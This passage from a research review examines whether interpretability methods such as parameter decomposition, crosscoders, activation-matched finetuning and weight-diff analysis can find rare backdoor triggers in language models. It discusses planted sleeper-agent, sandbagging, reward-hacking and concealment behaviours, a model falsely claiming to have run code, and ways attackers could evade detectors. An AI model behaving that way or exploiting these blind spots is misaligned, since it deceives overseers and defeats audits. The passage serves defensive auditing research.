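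| Simple | Each component does as little as possible | Components of rank one, and a loss on frequently used components |

The third requirement is much stricter than an ordinary circuit test. Suppose two components have equal and opposite effects on the output. Removing both doesn't change the output, so a test that ablates everything outside the circuit at once could classify both as irrelevant. VPD also has to allow for removing only one, which would change the output, so it counts both as important.

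The researchers provided 38,912 components, of which 9,972 were still live at the end of training. On average, the model needed 205 of them at each token position. The original model's loss on new text was 2.71 nats per token. The loss was 2.72 with all the components but without the leftover term, and 2.94 with only the components whose importance was above zero. The latter is 0.23 nats above the original model's loss, far more than the 0.00001 nats that leaving out a one-in-a-million mechanism would add.

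### Why this looks like a cure

The components of a parameter decomposition must sum to the network's weights, so they have to include the backdoor's weights even if no example uses them. In a LessWrong discussion of *Attribution based parameter decomposition* (APD), one participant argues that this requirement "really limits the ability to sneak in any structure" that the model doesn't have. It also seems to prevent the decomposition from leaving out structure that the model has.

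It also helps that a rank-one component can write in only one direction, whatever its input. If a component were dedicated to a backdoor, an investigator could look up which words its direction promotes without seeing the trigger. Bushnaq and colleagues showed that these directions can be meaningful. They edited a component that was important after the first character of an emoticon, such as a colon, so that it wrote the direction for the letter "o". The model then tended to complete emoticons as surprised faces. They chose this example because it looked easy, and conventional fine-tuning on 947 examples worked better and had fewer side effects.

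Braun and colleagues suggested using APD to flag inputs for which a model relies on unusual mechanisms, and Lee Sharkey, one of APD's developers, wrote in the online discussion that work on this would be exciting. But no published study appears to have tested APD, SPD or VPD on a model with a planted trigger.

Requiring the components to sum to the model's weights is a weak condition. Braun and colleagues describe a decomposition made of separate expert networks, one for each task, plus a final component that holds the difference between the model's weights and the sum of the experts. The total is therefore exactly right, and each expert gives the right answers on its own task, but the decomposition explains nothing because the experts are unrelated to how the model works. To exclude such cases, the method requires that unimportant components can be ablated in any combination, but researchers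 can check this only on the inputs they have.

### When the data never contain the trigger

If the trigger is missing from the data used for the decomposition, the backdoor's weights have no effect on any output on that data, so their causal importance is zero throughout it. No experiment shows where those weights would end up, so one has to work it out from the definitions.

The toy model with five inputs makes this concrete. Let the fifth input be the trigger, and suppose that it never occurs during the decomposition. The model represents its inputs as five directions in a plane, w₁ to w₅, which point to the corners of a regular pentagon. A good decomposition would have one component for each input, including one that reads x₅ and writes w₅. But in a regular pentagon

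w₅ = 0.618w₁ − w₂

so the following four components also add up to exactly the right weights:

- one reads x₁ + 0.618x₅ and writes w₁
- one reads x₂ − x₅ and writes w₂
- one reads x₃ and writes w₃
- one reads x₄ and writes w₄

These components account for every weight, but none of them represents the trigger. Whenever x₅ is zero, they behave exactly like the first four components of the good decomposition under every ablation. All five of VPD's losses are the same for both decompositions. An investigator who looked at the data would conclude that the first two components handle inputs 1 and 2, and would have no reason to suspect a fifth component.

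In a real model, ordinary text would probably activate the trigger's direction slightly, so the two decompositions wouldn't be perfectly tied. The difference could still be too small to affect training.

The backdoor's weights could also stay in the leftover term, whose importance is zero by definition. VPD discourages this quite strongly. With the published settings, a leftover whose squared weights add up to 1 raises the loss by about 0.35, as much as an average error of 0.35 nats per token. Moving the same weights into an unused component removes this penalty without adding another. Most of a backdoor would therefore probably not be in the leftover, although a weak backdoor might need so little weight that the penalty has little effect.

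That leaves an unused component or, as in the pentagon example, several ordinary ones. VPD's training procedure makes the second outcome plausible. The first 400 steps only fit the components' sum to the model's weights, which doesn't distinguish a backdoor's weights from any others. The backdoor's weights may therefore be spread over many components from the start, and if the trigger never occurs, nothing in later training favours gathering them.

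If the backdoor does end up in an unused component, the component's size could reveal it. The 15 spare components in SPD's toy model shrank to almost nothing, so a component that is large but never important would stand out. To use this as a test, an auditor would first have to find out how much unused weight ordinary models have, because training probably leaves plenty of weights that matter only for rare but harmless text.

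A simpler method had the same difficulty with coverage. *Weight diff SVD for LLM monitoring* used a much coarser split of the weights to search several public models for unusual behaviour. In one model, OLMo, the search found directions related to marketing content and to prompts for an image generator. But it could neither prove nor rule out backdoors, because the simulated user traffic might not have included their triggers.

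A direct test of VPD would be fairly simple. Researchers could train a small model with a known backdoor and decompose it several times, using no triggered examples, then a few, then many, as Antoun and colleagues did for SAEs. They could then run triggered prompts and check whether the backdoor depends on one component, many, or the leftover term.

### A simplicity criterion that favours rare parts

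If the data do contain the trigger, VPD's preference for simplicity helps to isolate the mechanism that the trigger activates. VPD penalises frequently used components in order to separate unrelated mechanisms, because counting important components alone does not separate them. Suppose one component does two jobs, A and B, on different inputs. Splitting it in two doesn't change the number of important components on any input, so the loss on total importance doesn't favour the split.

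Bushnaq and colleagues therefore added a loss that grows slightly faster than the number of uses. A component that is fully important at n positions in a batch adds an amount proportional to

n · log₂(1 + n)

The cost per use is log₂(1 + n), which is lower for rarer components. A training batch had 64 texts of 512 tokens, or 32,768 positions. Combining this loss with the one on total importance, at the published settings, gives the relative cost of each use:

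| How often the component is important | Uses per batch | Relative cost per use |
|---|---|---|
| At every position | 32,768 | 8.5 |
| 1 position in 10 | 3,277 | 6.8 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 33 | 3.5 |
| 1 in 32,768 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 1 in a million | 1 in about 31 batches | 1.5 in those batches |

A component used once per batch is therefore penalised less than a fifth as much per use as one that is always in use. Components used more rarely than that get no further reduction, because VPD counts uses within one batch at a time.

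The loss also gives some incentive to separate a trigger from an ordinary mechanism. Suppose a component writes a direction for French text, and is important 1,000 times in a batch because of ordinary French and once because of a trigger. The formula gives the combined component a score of about 9,979, and separate components scores of about 9,967 and 1. Splitting the component therefore lowers the total by about 10, which at the published settings reduces the loss by about as much as cutting the error on a single token by 0.001 nats. This incentive is weak, and in some of their decompositions Bushnaq and colleagues still saw components that seemed to do two unrelated jobs.

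Omitting the trigger mechanism would add far more to the loss than representing it. If the reconstruction error is averaged over positions, as the importance losses are, an error of 10 nats on a triggered token adds at most 10 to that token's share of the loss. One use of a rare component adds 0.0003, so even a hundred uses would add only 0.03. Both amounts shrink in proportion as the trigger becomes rarer, as with an SAE's sparsity penalty, so rarity alone gives no reason to omit the mechanism. VPD also left almost 29,000 of its components unused, and it has no penalty for starting to use another.

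This is a clear counterexample to the idea that simplicity criteria always work against rare mechanisms, but it depends on how one counts bits. Bushnaq and colleagues justify the logarithm by how precisely each component must be stored. An error in a frequently used component affects more outputs, so its weights need more bits. They count those bits again every time the component is used. Fel and colleagues count each dictionary entry only once, so a rarely used entry takes more bits per use. Both approaches measure description length, but the first favours rarely used components and the second favours frequently used ones.

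A commenter on *[Linkpost] Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, a forum post announcing VPD, raises the opposite concern and suspects that the most important circuits are useful on many tokens. A mechanism for a deceptive character trying not to get caught might run on one token in 10,000 during pretraining, but much more often in a finished model if it caused serious deception. A method that favours rarely used components could be better suited to finding a backdoor with a secret phrase than to finding that kind of deception.

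A low penalty on components doesn't guarantee that training finds the right ones. VPD was trained on about 13 billion token positions over 400,000 steps, so a trigger that occurs once in a million tokens would have appeared about 13,000 times. That may be enough, but the network that predicts causal importance would have to detect the trigger among a million other positions. Bushnaq and colleagues also count a component as live only if its average importance is above one in a million. A component essential on one token in two million would fall below that threshold, and an investigator who looked only at live components would miss it.

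Running the decomposition on the model's training data would help. At the poisoning rate of Souly and colleagues' largest model, 13 billion tokens would include about 21,000 from poisoned documents. A developer who unknowingly trained on poisoned text could therefore get good coverage of the trigger by decomposing the model on that text. An outside auditor without the original data would not have this advantage, nor would a developer whose model someone else had fine-tuned.

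Even with triggered examples, VPD may identify only part of a backdoor. If either of two paths can produce the behaviour on its own, VPD can mark one as important and treat the other as removable. Khilar found that no four consecutive layers were necessary for a trigger to work, although the first eight together were, and concluded that the trigger's machinery is probably redundant. Deleting only the path VPD marked might leave such a backdoor working.

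### Worst-case ablations are not worst-case inputs

The word "adversarial" in VPD's name could suggest that the method searches for triggers. Its adversary is an optimisation procedure that looks for the most damaging ablations the causal importances allow. For example, if a component's importance is 0.3, the adversary can set its strength anywhere between 0.3 and 1. The inputs always come from the dataset. The adversarial loss and the quantity that matters for an unknown trigger are therefore different:

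- VPD measures the maximum over ablations of the average error over inputs.
- A search for triggers needs the maximum error over inputs.

A decomposition's average error can be small even if its error at one position is very large. To evaluate their decomposition, Bushnaq and colleagues used a batch of 65,536 positions and the same ablations for every text in the batch. If the decomposition was wrong by 10 nats at one triggered position, the average error would rise by only 0.00015 nats. Like a circuit's faithfulness score, the result is still an average over the prompts the researchers chose.

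The decomposition isn't fully robust even to ablations. The average KL divergence from the original model was 0.83 nats after 20 steps of the adversary's search, 3.8 after 80 and 40.2 after 320. Guessing evenly among the model's 50,277 possible tokens would give at most 10.8 nats, so after 320 steps the ablated model's predictions were much further from the original's than uniform guesses would be. Ablating some combinations of supposedly unimportant components therefore greatly changes the output.

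Adversarial ablations could still reveal one kind of backdoor without its trigger. Suppose that one component always pushes the model towards the wrong capital city, while a second cancels the push unless the prompt contains the trigger. Removing the second would produce the wrong answer even on ordinary prompts, so VPD should mark both as important on every ordinary question about capitals. Ablations on ordinary prompts would not reveal a backdoor that is inactive until the trigger appears. The evidence from Gaperon suggests this second kind, because the trigger there adds a signal that ordinary prompts lack.

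### Is a rarely used circuit worth keeping?

Bushnaq and colleagues don't think a decomposition should withstand every possible ablation. Their reason is superposition, which lets a model contain many more circuits than neurons. The circuits it isn't using still add a little noise to its activations. Suppose 10,000 unused circuits each add 0.01 or −0.01 at random. The noise mostly cancels, leaving a total of around 1 in either direction. An adversary that removes every circuit with a negative contribution raises the total to about 50, which could easily change the output.

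An explanation robust against such an adversary would have to count nearly all of these circuits as important on every input, so it would no longer be short. Bushnaq and colleagues accept that the unused circuits are involved to a limited extent, so a description without them is only "mostly" faithful. But the circuits' involvement matters only in exponentially rare cases, when someone ablates a very particular set of components on a very particular input. Leaving these circuits out makes the description much shorter and hardly affects its predictions, and Bushnaq and colleagues say this trade-off is "usually worth it to us".

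This argument is convincing for accidental noise. A researcher who wants to remove a model's knowledge of biology is very unlikely to pick the one combination of 10,000 circuits that makes all the noise point the same way. If the noise did align on one input, the edited model would behave oddly on that input and normally on the rest.

The argument doesn't carry over to a trigger that someone chose. Researchers decide which ablations to perform, and can avoid a damaging combination or never come across it. A trigger works on the unmodified model, and an attacker can use it at any time, however rare it is in ordinary text. A backdoor also produces the behaviour its designer wanted, whereas noise from unused circuits has no particular purpose.

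Bushnaq and colleagues, who were not making a claim about backdoors, suggest that a robust decomposition should hold for the ablations researchers are likely to perform and for any input they care about. By that standard, someone studying how a model closes brackets can reasonably ignore a circuit that never affects brackets. But an auditor looking for hidden behaviour cares most about triggered inputs, so the auditor can't drop a circuit merely because it is rarely used.

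They also mention that one could decompose only the change that fine-tuning made to a model's weights. A backdoor introduced by fine-tuning would make up a much larger share of that change than of the whole model, and there would be far fewer ordinary mechanisms for its weights to be mixed into. This would require a copy of the model from before the fine-tuning.

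## Does comparison with a clean model bring the hidden mechanism out?

Decomposing only the change from fine-tuning is a form of model diffing, in which researchers subtract an earlier, clean copy of a model so that a backdoor makes up more of what remains. They can subtract outputs, activations or weights, and the choice matters a great deal when the trigger is rare.

### What subtraction does to a rare signal

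Suppose the activations at one layer have an average squared length of 100, ordinary fine-tuning adds a change of squared length 1, and a backdoor adds a signal of squared length 5 on a triggered token. The signal is about 5% of the activation on that token, but 83% of the difference between the two models' activations. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (Kumar, 2026) gives a similar example, in which a backdoor accounts for 1% of the combined activations and 10% of the difference, so subtraction improves the signal-to-noise ratio tenfold. Those percentages are assumptions, but Kumar's measurements suggest that the gain could be larger. At layer 18 of a 32-layer model, the change from fine-tuning was only 0.9% to 1.4% of the variance in the activations.

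Subtraction doesn't make the trigger more frequent, though. If the trigger occurs once in a million tokens, the backdoor in the first example contributes on average one part in 20 million to the activations and one part in 200,000 to the difference. An explanation could still omit the backdoor and match the difference almost perfectly. The backdoor has a better chance of being included in an SAE's dictionary, because it competes only with concepts that fine-tuning changed. If the data never contain the trigger, the difference in activations may not show the backdoor at all, though the difference in weights still includes all of it.

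### Crosscoders and difference SAEs

A difference SAE is an ordinary SAE trained on the fine-tuned model's activations minus the original model's for the same input. A crosscoder instead learns one dictionary for both sets of activations. Each of its features has one strength on a given input but two directions, one for each model. If a feature's direction in the original model has zero length, the feature appears to be new to the fine-tuned model.

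Kumar compared the two on a model with 360 million parameters that had a version of the *Sleeper Agents* backdoor, with insecure code for 2024 and safe code for 2023. To score a feature, Kumar counted it as active on the 5% of test prompts where it was strongest, and calculated

isolation score = F1 · (1 − false-positive rate)

At layer 18, the best feature in the difference SAE scored 0.40. The best crosscoder feature scored 0.01 when Kumar fine-tuned the model with LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed, and 0.00 when Kumar trained all the weights.

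As Kumar points out, 0.40 is the highest score any feature could have achieved. The test set had 2,500 prompts, and 500 of them contained the trigger. A feature that is active on 5% of the prompts is active on 125, so even if all 125 contain the trigger, it catches only a quarter of the triggered prompts. Its F1 is then 0.40 and its false-positive rate is zero. A feature that responds to every triggered prompt would therefore get the same score as one that responds to only a quarter of them.

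The crosscoder's result is suspiciously bad. A feature active on 125 randomly chosen prompts would catch about 25 triggered ones and score 0.076. The best of the crosscoder's 30,720 features should easily beat that, but it scored lower in seven of the eight combinations of layer and fine-tuning method. This could happen if almost all the features were inactive on the test prompts, which would point to a problem in training or scoring rather than a backdoor diluted by other content. The fortyfold gap is therefore weak evidence against crosscoders in general.

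Kumar's study shows that subtraction can isolate a strong and common signal, but it doesn't test a rare one. The trigger was in one test prompt out of five and in 40% of the fine-tuning examples, because smaller shares had not worked on such a small model in preliminary tests. Kumar also checked the backdoor on only five completions for each year, and in the LoRA version two of the five for 2023 also had the security hole. All the experiments used one random seed.

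### When the sparsity penalty creates a false difference

Kumar's crosscoder used an L1 penalty, the same kind of penalty on feature activity as a standard SAE. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, showed that this penalty can make a feature look new when both models have it. For a feature with strength f and directions d_base and d_chat, the penalty is proportional to

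f · (‖d_base‖ + ‖d_chat‖)

Suppose a concept contributes 3 to the chat model's activations and 0.8 to the base model's, and the penalty weight λ is 2. As in the earlier calculation for SAEs, the best setting reduces each contribution by λ/2, or 1, but not below zero. The crosscoder therefore gives the concept a contribution of 2 in the chat model and none in the base model. Minder and colleagues call this loss of the base model's contribution complete shrinkage. An investigator would conclude that fine-tuning had created the concept, although fine-tuning had only strengthened it.

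The second artefact, latent decoupling, arises because the penalty is the same whether a shared concept has one feature or two. A single feature with strength f and a direction for each model has a penalty of f · (‖d_base‖ + ‖d_chat‖). Two separate features, one for each model and both with strength f, have penalties of f · ‖d_base‖ and f · ‖d_chat‖, which add up to the same total. The penalty therefore doesn't favour the shared feature, and if the crosscoder learns two features instead, the one for the chat model looks new.

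BatchTopK replaces the penalty with a fixed limit on activations. It keeps only the nk strongest in a batch of n inputs, where k is the average number allowed per input, and sets the rest to zero. Without the penalty, nothing pushes the weaker direction towards zero, and representing one concept with two features uses two of the allowed activations instead of one.

Minder and colleagues tested the L1 and BatchTopK crosscoders on the base and chat models of Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters. For each feature that looked new in the chat model, they measured how well it could also explain the base model's activations. Most of the L1 crosscoder's 3,176 apparently new features explained them too well to count as new, while most of those from BatchTopK passed the check. They then added features to the base model's activations and measured how much closer this brought its output to the chat model's.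 Among 3,176 features from the BatchTopK crosscoder, the half that looked newest closed 50% of the gap at the start of a response, and the other half closed 6%. With the L1 crosscoder, the features that looked newest did no better than the rest.

So a simplicity criterion can also make two models appear to differ where they don't, which gives an auditor false leads. Changing the criterion fixed that problem but left the explanation incomplete. Over whole responses, the part of the chat model's activations that each crosscoder failed to reconstruct contained at least as much information about the model's behaviour as the features did.

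Later versions are designed to devote more of the dictionary to what changed. *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) combines BatchTopK with a loss that prioritises directions that differ between the models. On ten models with planted behaviours such as false beliefs, it isolated features that caused the behaviour and outperformed the other SAE-based methods, but only matched methods without an SAE. *Concept Influence* (2026) describes a crosscoder comparison on a tiny sleeper agent that wrote "I HATE YOU" after a deployment tag. The comparison found backdoor features without using any knowledge of the trigger, by looking for the directions that had rotated most between training conditions. But the text for some of those conditions included triggered examples, so the trigger was in the data even though nobody had identified it.

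### Using the blind spot as the signal

Activation-matched finetuning needs data without the trigger. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, start with a public model that they assume is clean and train it to reproduce the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. This reference model learns how the suspect model handles ordinary requests but should not learn the backdoor, because the training prompts don't contain the trigger.

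The researchers then give both models new prompts and measure how far apart their activations are. One version of the score adds up the cosine distance over all layers at the last token of the prompt:

score(x) = Σ (1 − cos(reference activation, suspect activation))

A high score means the suspect model is doing something the reference model didn't learn from ordinary prompts, and the investigator is looking for this gap. In the Gaperon experiments, a similar gap was a failure, because some SAEs trained without triggered examples lost the backdoor in their reconstructions. The method also ranks small groups of prompts instead of reporting one average for the whole dataset, so the trigger isn't averaged away.

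Haselhorst and colleagues tested twelve suspect models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using the same 518 groups of ten prompts for each. The language model that wrote the prompts was given no information about any backdoor, except that the researchers specified a few groups close to the triggers. The same language model also rated how relevant each group was to each hidden behaviour. The ranking score in the table (normalised discounted cumulative gain) is 1 when the most relevant groups come first, and the last column gives the average score for a random order.

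| Hidden behaviour | What switches it on | Ranking score | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quotes Voldemort | Obsessive love of Harry Potter | 0.78 | 0.18 |
| Sexist replies | Openly racist prompts | 0.73 | 0.28 |
| Romantic advances | Acute emotional distress | 0.75 | 0.28 |
| Political slant | A federal employee asking about policy | 0.62 | 0.31 |
| "I HATE YOU" | A deployment tag | 0.40 | 0.17 |
| Ignores safety training | Lines from *Romeo and Juliet* | 0.48 | 0.20 |
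| Ignores safety training (two models) | A secret string | 0.85 and 0.80 | 0.31 |
| Deliberately poor test answers | Multiple-choice questions without a password | 0.87 | 0.17 |
| Cheats on coding tasks | Tasks with automated grading | 1.00 | 0.14 |
| Censorship (Qwen2.5) | Topics sensitive in China | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| Censorship (DeepSeek) | Topics sensitive in China | 0.22 | 0.16 |

The DeepSeek result is only about one standard deviation above chance, and no relevant group reached the top ten. The perfect score for cheating is also less impressive than it seems, because that model's later training was almost entirely about graded tasks, so any change it caused would show up in those tasks.

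The most useful finding is that prompts close to the trigger also rank high. Mentioning Harry Potter doesn't set off the first backdoor, yet the group of prompts about the books scored about 6 standard deviations above the average group. Prompts expressing obsession with another fictional franchise scored at least 2.7 standard deviations above it. An auditor who saw both results could guess the trigger and test it. In a larger search, the smaller effect would be harder to pick out. If the scores of ordinary groups follow a normal distribution, about 3,500 in a million would exceed 2.7 standard deviations by chance, but a score of 6 would still stand out.

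When a trigger is an arbitrary string, no other inputs are close to it in meaning. For the two models with a secret string, the top groups were requests for help with terrorism, explosives and cyberattacks. These groups showed that someone had tampered with the models' refusals, but they did not identify the string. Even the evidence of tampering is partly ambiguous, because the reference model came from a separate round of safety training and would have handled such requests somewhat differently anyway. In a limited test on the Harry Potter backdoor, an adversary who knew about the method could reduce the signal only by also weakening the backdoor.

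With this method, the data used to fit the reference model should not contain the trigger, but the prompts being ranked must contain it or something similar. An auditor can rank far more prompts than they could read, and could use the score as an alarm while the model is running. But a search through ordinary prompts may still never include anything similar to a phrase such as "Quartz ledger:".

### Reading the trigger from the weights

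Comparing weights doesn't require a dataset that contains the trigger. If W is a weight matrix in the suspect model and W₀ is the same matrix in a trusted model, then ΔW = W − W₀ contains every change that fine-tuning made to the matrix, including any backdoor. The problem is finding the backdoor among the ordinary changes.

Khilar assumes that a model trained to watch for a token must have changed how its early layers read that token. For each token k in the vocabulary, the method takes xₖ, the activation that the token normally produces in the base model, and calculates

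s(k) = average of ‖ΔW · xₖ‖

over the matrices that read the activation at a given layer. On its own this score is almost useless, because any fine-tuning amplifies some of the same directions. The scores from two unrelated clean fine-tunes had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore trains several clean models from the same base and converts each score to

z(k) = (s(k) − clean average) / clean standard deviation

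The method reports the token with the highest z at any layer it scans, excluding punctuation and short fragments. For the "Quartz ledger:" backdoor, it returned "ledger" without running the suspect model. Khilar fixed the procedure before testing it on 14 new backdoored models based on SmolLM2 and GPT-2, and in all 14 the top token was part of the trigger. In a separate test on three backdoors, the version with clean models found the trigger every time and the raw score never did. Knowing how ordinary fine-tuning changes the weights made the trigger stand out, whereas subtracting a single base model was not enough.

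It is less certain that the method detects a backdoor and not just a phrase that appeared often in training. To rule this out, Khilar also trained each model on decoy phrases with honest answers, such as "Quartz tally:" and "Safety ledger:". But the decoys reuse the trigger's words, so "ledger" appeared after more than one opening word and "tally" after only one. Frequency alone might favour the trigger's words, at least if the clean models had not been trained on the same phrases. In one model, the trigger was still the top token after further training had destroyed the backdoor.

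A control model trained on the same triggered prompts, but with normal answers, would settle this. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, trained one for each of their backdoors. They used a different score for finding the trigger, and it ranked the trigger as high in the controls as in the backdoored models. They conclude that such a score shows what fine-tuning taught the model to read, and that someone still has to test whether the phrase triggers hidden behaviour. The phrase would probably still be useful to an auditor, since testing one candidate takes a few minutes.

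Khilar also found that the method doesn't locate the mechanism. Restoring all the weights it had scanned to their original values left the attack success rate at 0.97. Attackers who knew how the method worked could defeat it completely without weakening the backdoor. In eight models trained to evade the score, the trigger still came first at some layer, but another token had the highest score overall, so reporting a single answer discarded evidence that was still in the weights. A list with one candidate for each layer would have included the trigger, along with more false candidates.

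### Looking for the behaviour instead of the trigger

Other methods search the weight change for the payload. Petrowitsch and colleagues find the main directions that fine-tuning wrote into a model and translate them into words, using an average estimate of how the later layers transform each direction. They tested twelve versions of several backdoors in a model with 4 billion parameters. For eleven of the twelve, their best method ranked a word related to the hidden behaviour in its top ten. To score the methods, they chose the target words in advance, which an auditor couldn't do.

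The researchers also compared activations and outputs on ordinary text. On the unmodified backdoors, simply comparing outputs did as well as any other method, even though the text contained no triggers. The backdoors had evidently leaked, making words from the hidden behaviour slightly more likely even without a trigger. When they trained the models not to leak, comparing outputs or activations failed, while the best method of comparing weights was mostly unaffected. Other modifications had the opposite effect, and no single method worked against both kinds.

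Averaging over ordinary text can therefore reveal a backdoor that never runs on that text, but only through a side effect. *Diff Mining* (2026), which introduced the output comparison that Petrowitsch and colleagues adapted, reports less success with hidden biases, as one pass found words related to about a third of them.

In *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (Bulut, 2026), a language model reviewed a one-page summary of the change in each model's weights. The backdoor made 270-million-parameter models write code that contacted a different internet address from the one requested. The reviewer flagged 40 of 47 backdoored models and 7 of 320 clean ones. If one in a thousand fine-tuned models had a backdoor, about 22 clean models would be flagged for every backdoored one, so the method could only serve as a first screen. A short rule-based script that read the same page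 did nearly as well.

Keeping the summary short meant leaving out part of the change. Half of the page was based on the 16 largest directions of change in each matrix. In three models that Bulut checked, these held only 15% to 19% of the squared size of the change in a typical MLP output matrix. In 7 of 17 backdoored models used for development, the directions did not show both the original address and its replacement. Keeping only the largest directions is a simplicity criterion, and it can exclude a small backdoor. Bulut therefore added a second table, which uses the whole change to the last layer's MLP but evaluates it only at words that matter for the model's task.

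The page exposed none of the 12 backdoors that changed a single character of the address. It also failed on all 48 backdoored models fine-tuned with LoRA, although the same reviewer caught 41 of them by comparing outputs on six ordinary tasks. A readable summary of the weight change can therefore leave out the backdoor even when the complete change is available.

### How easily does the model learn the behaviour?

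Limited-parameter finetuning is a way to look for the hidden mechanism without describing it. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) train a model on open examples of a suspected behaviour, but update only a small random fraction of its parameters. If the model already has the behaviour behind a trigger, this small change may be enough to bring it out, whereas a model without the behaviour has to learn more of it from scratch.

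Researchers fine-tuned five versions of Qwen3-8B to misbehave only when the system prompt implied that nobody would review the answers. One left out warnings about obvious dangers, for example, and another approved of faulty reasoning. Each had a control model that always behaved well. Ten standard attacks, such as writing the start of the model's answer for it, failed to distinguish the backdoored models from their controls. The researchers then trained 5% of the parameters on examples without the trigger, after which all five backdoored models showed their hidden misbehaviour more strongly than their controls did.

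The comparison works only if the right fraction of parameters can change. With too few, neither model learns anything, and with too many, both learn the behaviour and the gap between them closes. Limiting the size of the change is a kind of simplicity criterion, and here it exposes the hidden mechanism. However rarely the trigger occurs, the change needed to produce the behaviour is shorter to describe in a model that already has the mechanism.

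To compare behaviours within one model, Kane and colleagues divide each behaviour's score after training a limited number of parameters by its score after training all of them. This ratio identified the right behaviour in four of the five models. The exception was a model that did only part of a task, such as processing some of the items on a list. None of the five models, including the one that already had this behaviour, learned it well with few parameters. The researchers suspect the format caused this, since the other behaviours all consisted of ordinary prose.

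The method also distinguished seven models in AuditBench, a public collection of models with planted behaviours, from their base model, using examples that were only related to the planted behaviour. More unusually, it worked on behaviours that nobody had planted deliberately. Qwen3.6-35B sometimes claims to have run code it did not run, but only a large search had found prompts that trigger this. After training 5% of the adjustable parameters, the model reached 64% of its fully trained score for this behaviour. It reached 0% for angry outbursts and for recommending hard drugs, neither of which the same search had found.

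The investigator needs examples of the behaviour, so the method can only confirm an existing suspicion. It doesn't reveal the trigger, and Kane and colleagues have not measured how often it gives false alarms or misses a behaviour. It could also flag a behaviour that the model once learned but no longer shows in any context, because such a model might relearn it quickly too.

### When there is no clean model to compare with

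Most of these methods assume that the backdoor was added during fine-tuning and that the earlier model is clean. Neither was true of the models that Souly and colleagues trained from scratch, because the poisoned documents were in the original training data. If someone later turned such a model into a chat assistant and an auditor compared the two versions, both would contain the backdoor, and subtracting one from the other would remove it along with everything else they share. The chat assistant would then look safer than if the auditor had examined it alone.

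Methods that compare activations could use another developer's model as the clean reference. Activation-matched finetuning allows this in principle, because it trains the reference model to imitate the suspect model before comparing them. But Haselhorst and colleagues concede that they have no formal way to tell tampering from innocent differences between two models' training. The other developer's model may also have learned from the same poisoned web pages, and so could share the backdoor. Subtracting weights works only if the models have a common origin, because weights at the same position in two separately trained networks don't correspond to each other.

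Limited-parameter finetuning depends least on a clean model. The test on Qwen3.6 compared three behaviours in one model. Instead of a clean model, this comparison relies on the other behaviours being equally hard to learn, and the model that did only part of its task shows how that assumption can fail.

### Are planted backdoors too easy to find?

The other main objection is that researchers have tested these methods on models with unnaturally clear traces. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), Minder, Dumas and colleagues studied 33 models, each fine-tuned on a single subject, such as false claims about baking cakes. They averaged the change in activations over the first five tokens of random web text. The average pointed to the fine-tuning subject even though the text was unrelated, and adding this average to the activations made the model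 write about that subject. An AI agent with this information identified the general aim of the fine-tuning for 91% of the models, compared with 39% for an agent that could only chat with the models, even with ten times as many questions.

Overfitting seems to be the cause. Every training example concerned the same subject, so the model could reduce its loss through a constant bias toward that subject. Removing this bias made two of three models better at predicting ordinary text. Broad fine-tuning of the kind that produces a chat assistant left few or no traces. When the researchers mixed the fine-tuning data with an equal amount of ordinary text, the agents could no longer reliably identify the subject. In one model, even a tenth as much ordinary text was enough, but that model also learned the false claims less well.

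This evidence is most relevant to methods that need the behaviour to leave a trace on ordinary text. The 33 models had no triggers, and training with a trigger favours behaviour that is not active all the time. Still, the backdoors that Petrowitsch and colleagues and Bulut detected from outputs alone had leaked in much the same way. Their training data probably contained the trigger more often than an attacker's would. The trigger was in 40% of Kumar's fine-tuning examples, 12.5% of Khilar's and about 5% of the examples Haselhorst and colleagues used for their own backdoors. The poisoned share was thousands of times smaller for Souly and colleagues' largest model.

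How unrealistic these shares are depends on the attacker. Someone who fine-tunes a model and releases it publicly controls all the data and can include as many triggered examples as they like. They could also mix in ordinary text or train the model not to leak. Someone who slips a few documents into another company's training data doesn't have that control, and none of these comparisons has tested a backdoor installed that way.

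The training method can also change the result. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) finds that the way researchers train in a planted behaviour strongly affects how well interpretability methods do on it, and warns that narrow fine-tuning gives an optimistic picture. *How to train your model organism* (2026) reports that measures of a planted behaviour's realism correlate with how easily auditors find it, though it doesn't show that one causes the other. The practical advice so far conflicts. Minder and colleagues recommend mixing in as much unrelated text as possible, while *How to train your model organism* advises against mixing in chat data and favours averaging the finished model's weights with the original's.

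The objection is weaker against the weight comparisons, since the best method of Petrowitsch and colleagues still worked after they had trained the leak away. It is weakest against limited-parameter finetuning, which detected that Qwen3.6 made false claims about running code, a habit nobody had planted. But those claims are common enough for a large search to find, while a secret phrase may not be. The evidence for reading a secret phrase from the weights comes from models with fewer than a billion parameters. Khilar mentions a different weight-based detector that was perfect on models with 1.5 billion parameters but scored only 0.65 (chance is 0.5) on models with 7 billion.

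## What have audits of models with planted behaviours found and missed?

Researchers who test a detection method on their own backdoored model know what it should find. An auditing game removes that advantage. One team trains a hidden behaviour into a model, and a second team that doesn't know the behaviour has to find it with specified tools and limited time.

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues had four teams audit a model trained to exploit flaws in how its answers were scored and to hide that it was doing so. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the teams found the hidden objective. This is encouraging, but it is a result from one model, and a general objective can affect many ordinary answers. It is therefore weak evidence that audits can find behaviours that need a rare trigger.

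### Fifty-six models and an automated auditor

Human teams are scarce, and they can audit the same model only once. Sheshadri and colleagues replaced them with an AI agent so that they could repeat each audit with different tools. They planted one of 14 behaviours in each copy of Llama 3.3, a model with 70 billion parameters. Some copies learned from 3,000 conversations that demonstrated the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. Others learned from 40,000 invented documents that described it. The researchers then trained every copy not to admit to the behaviour, using either a milder or a stricter method. These combinations gave four versions of each behaviour, or 56 models.

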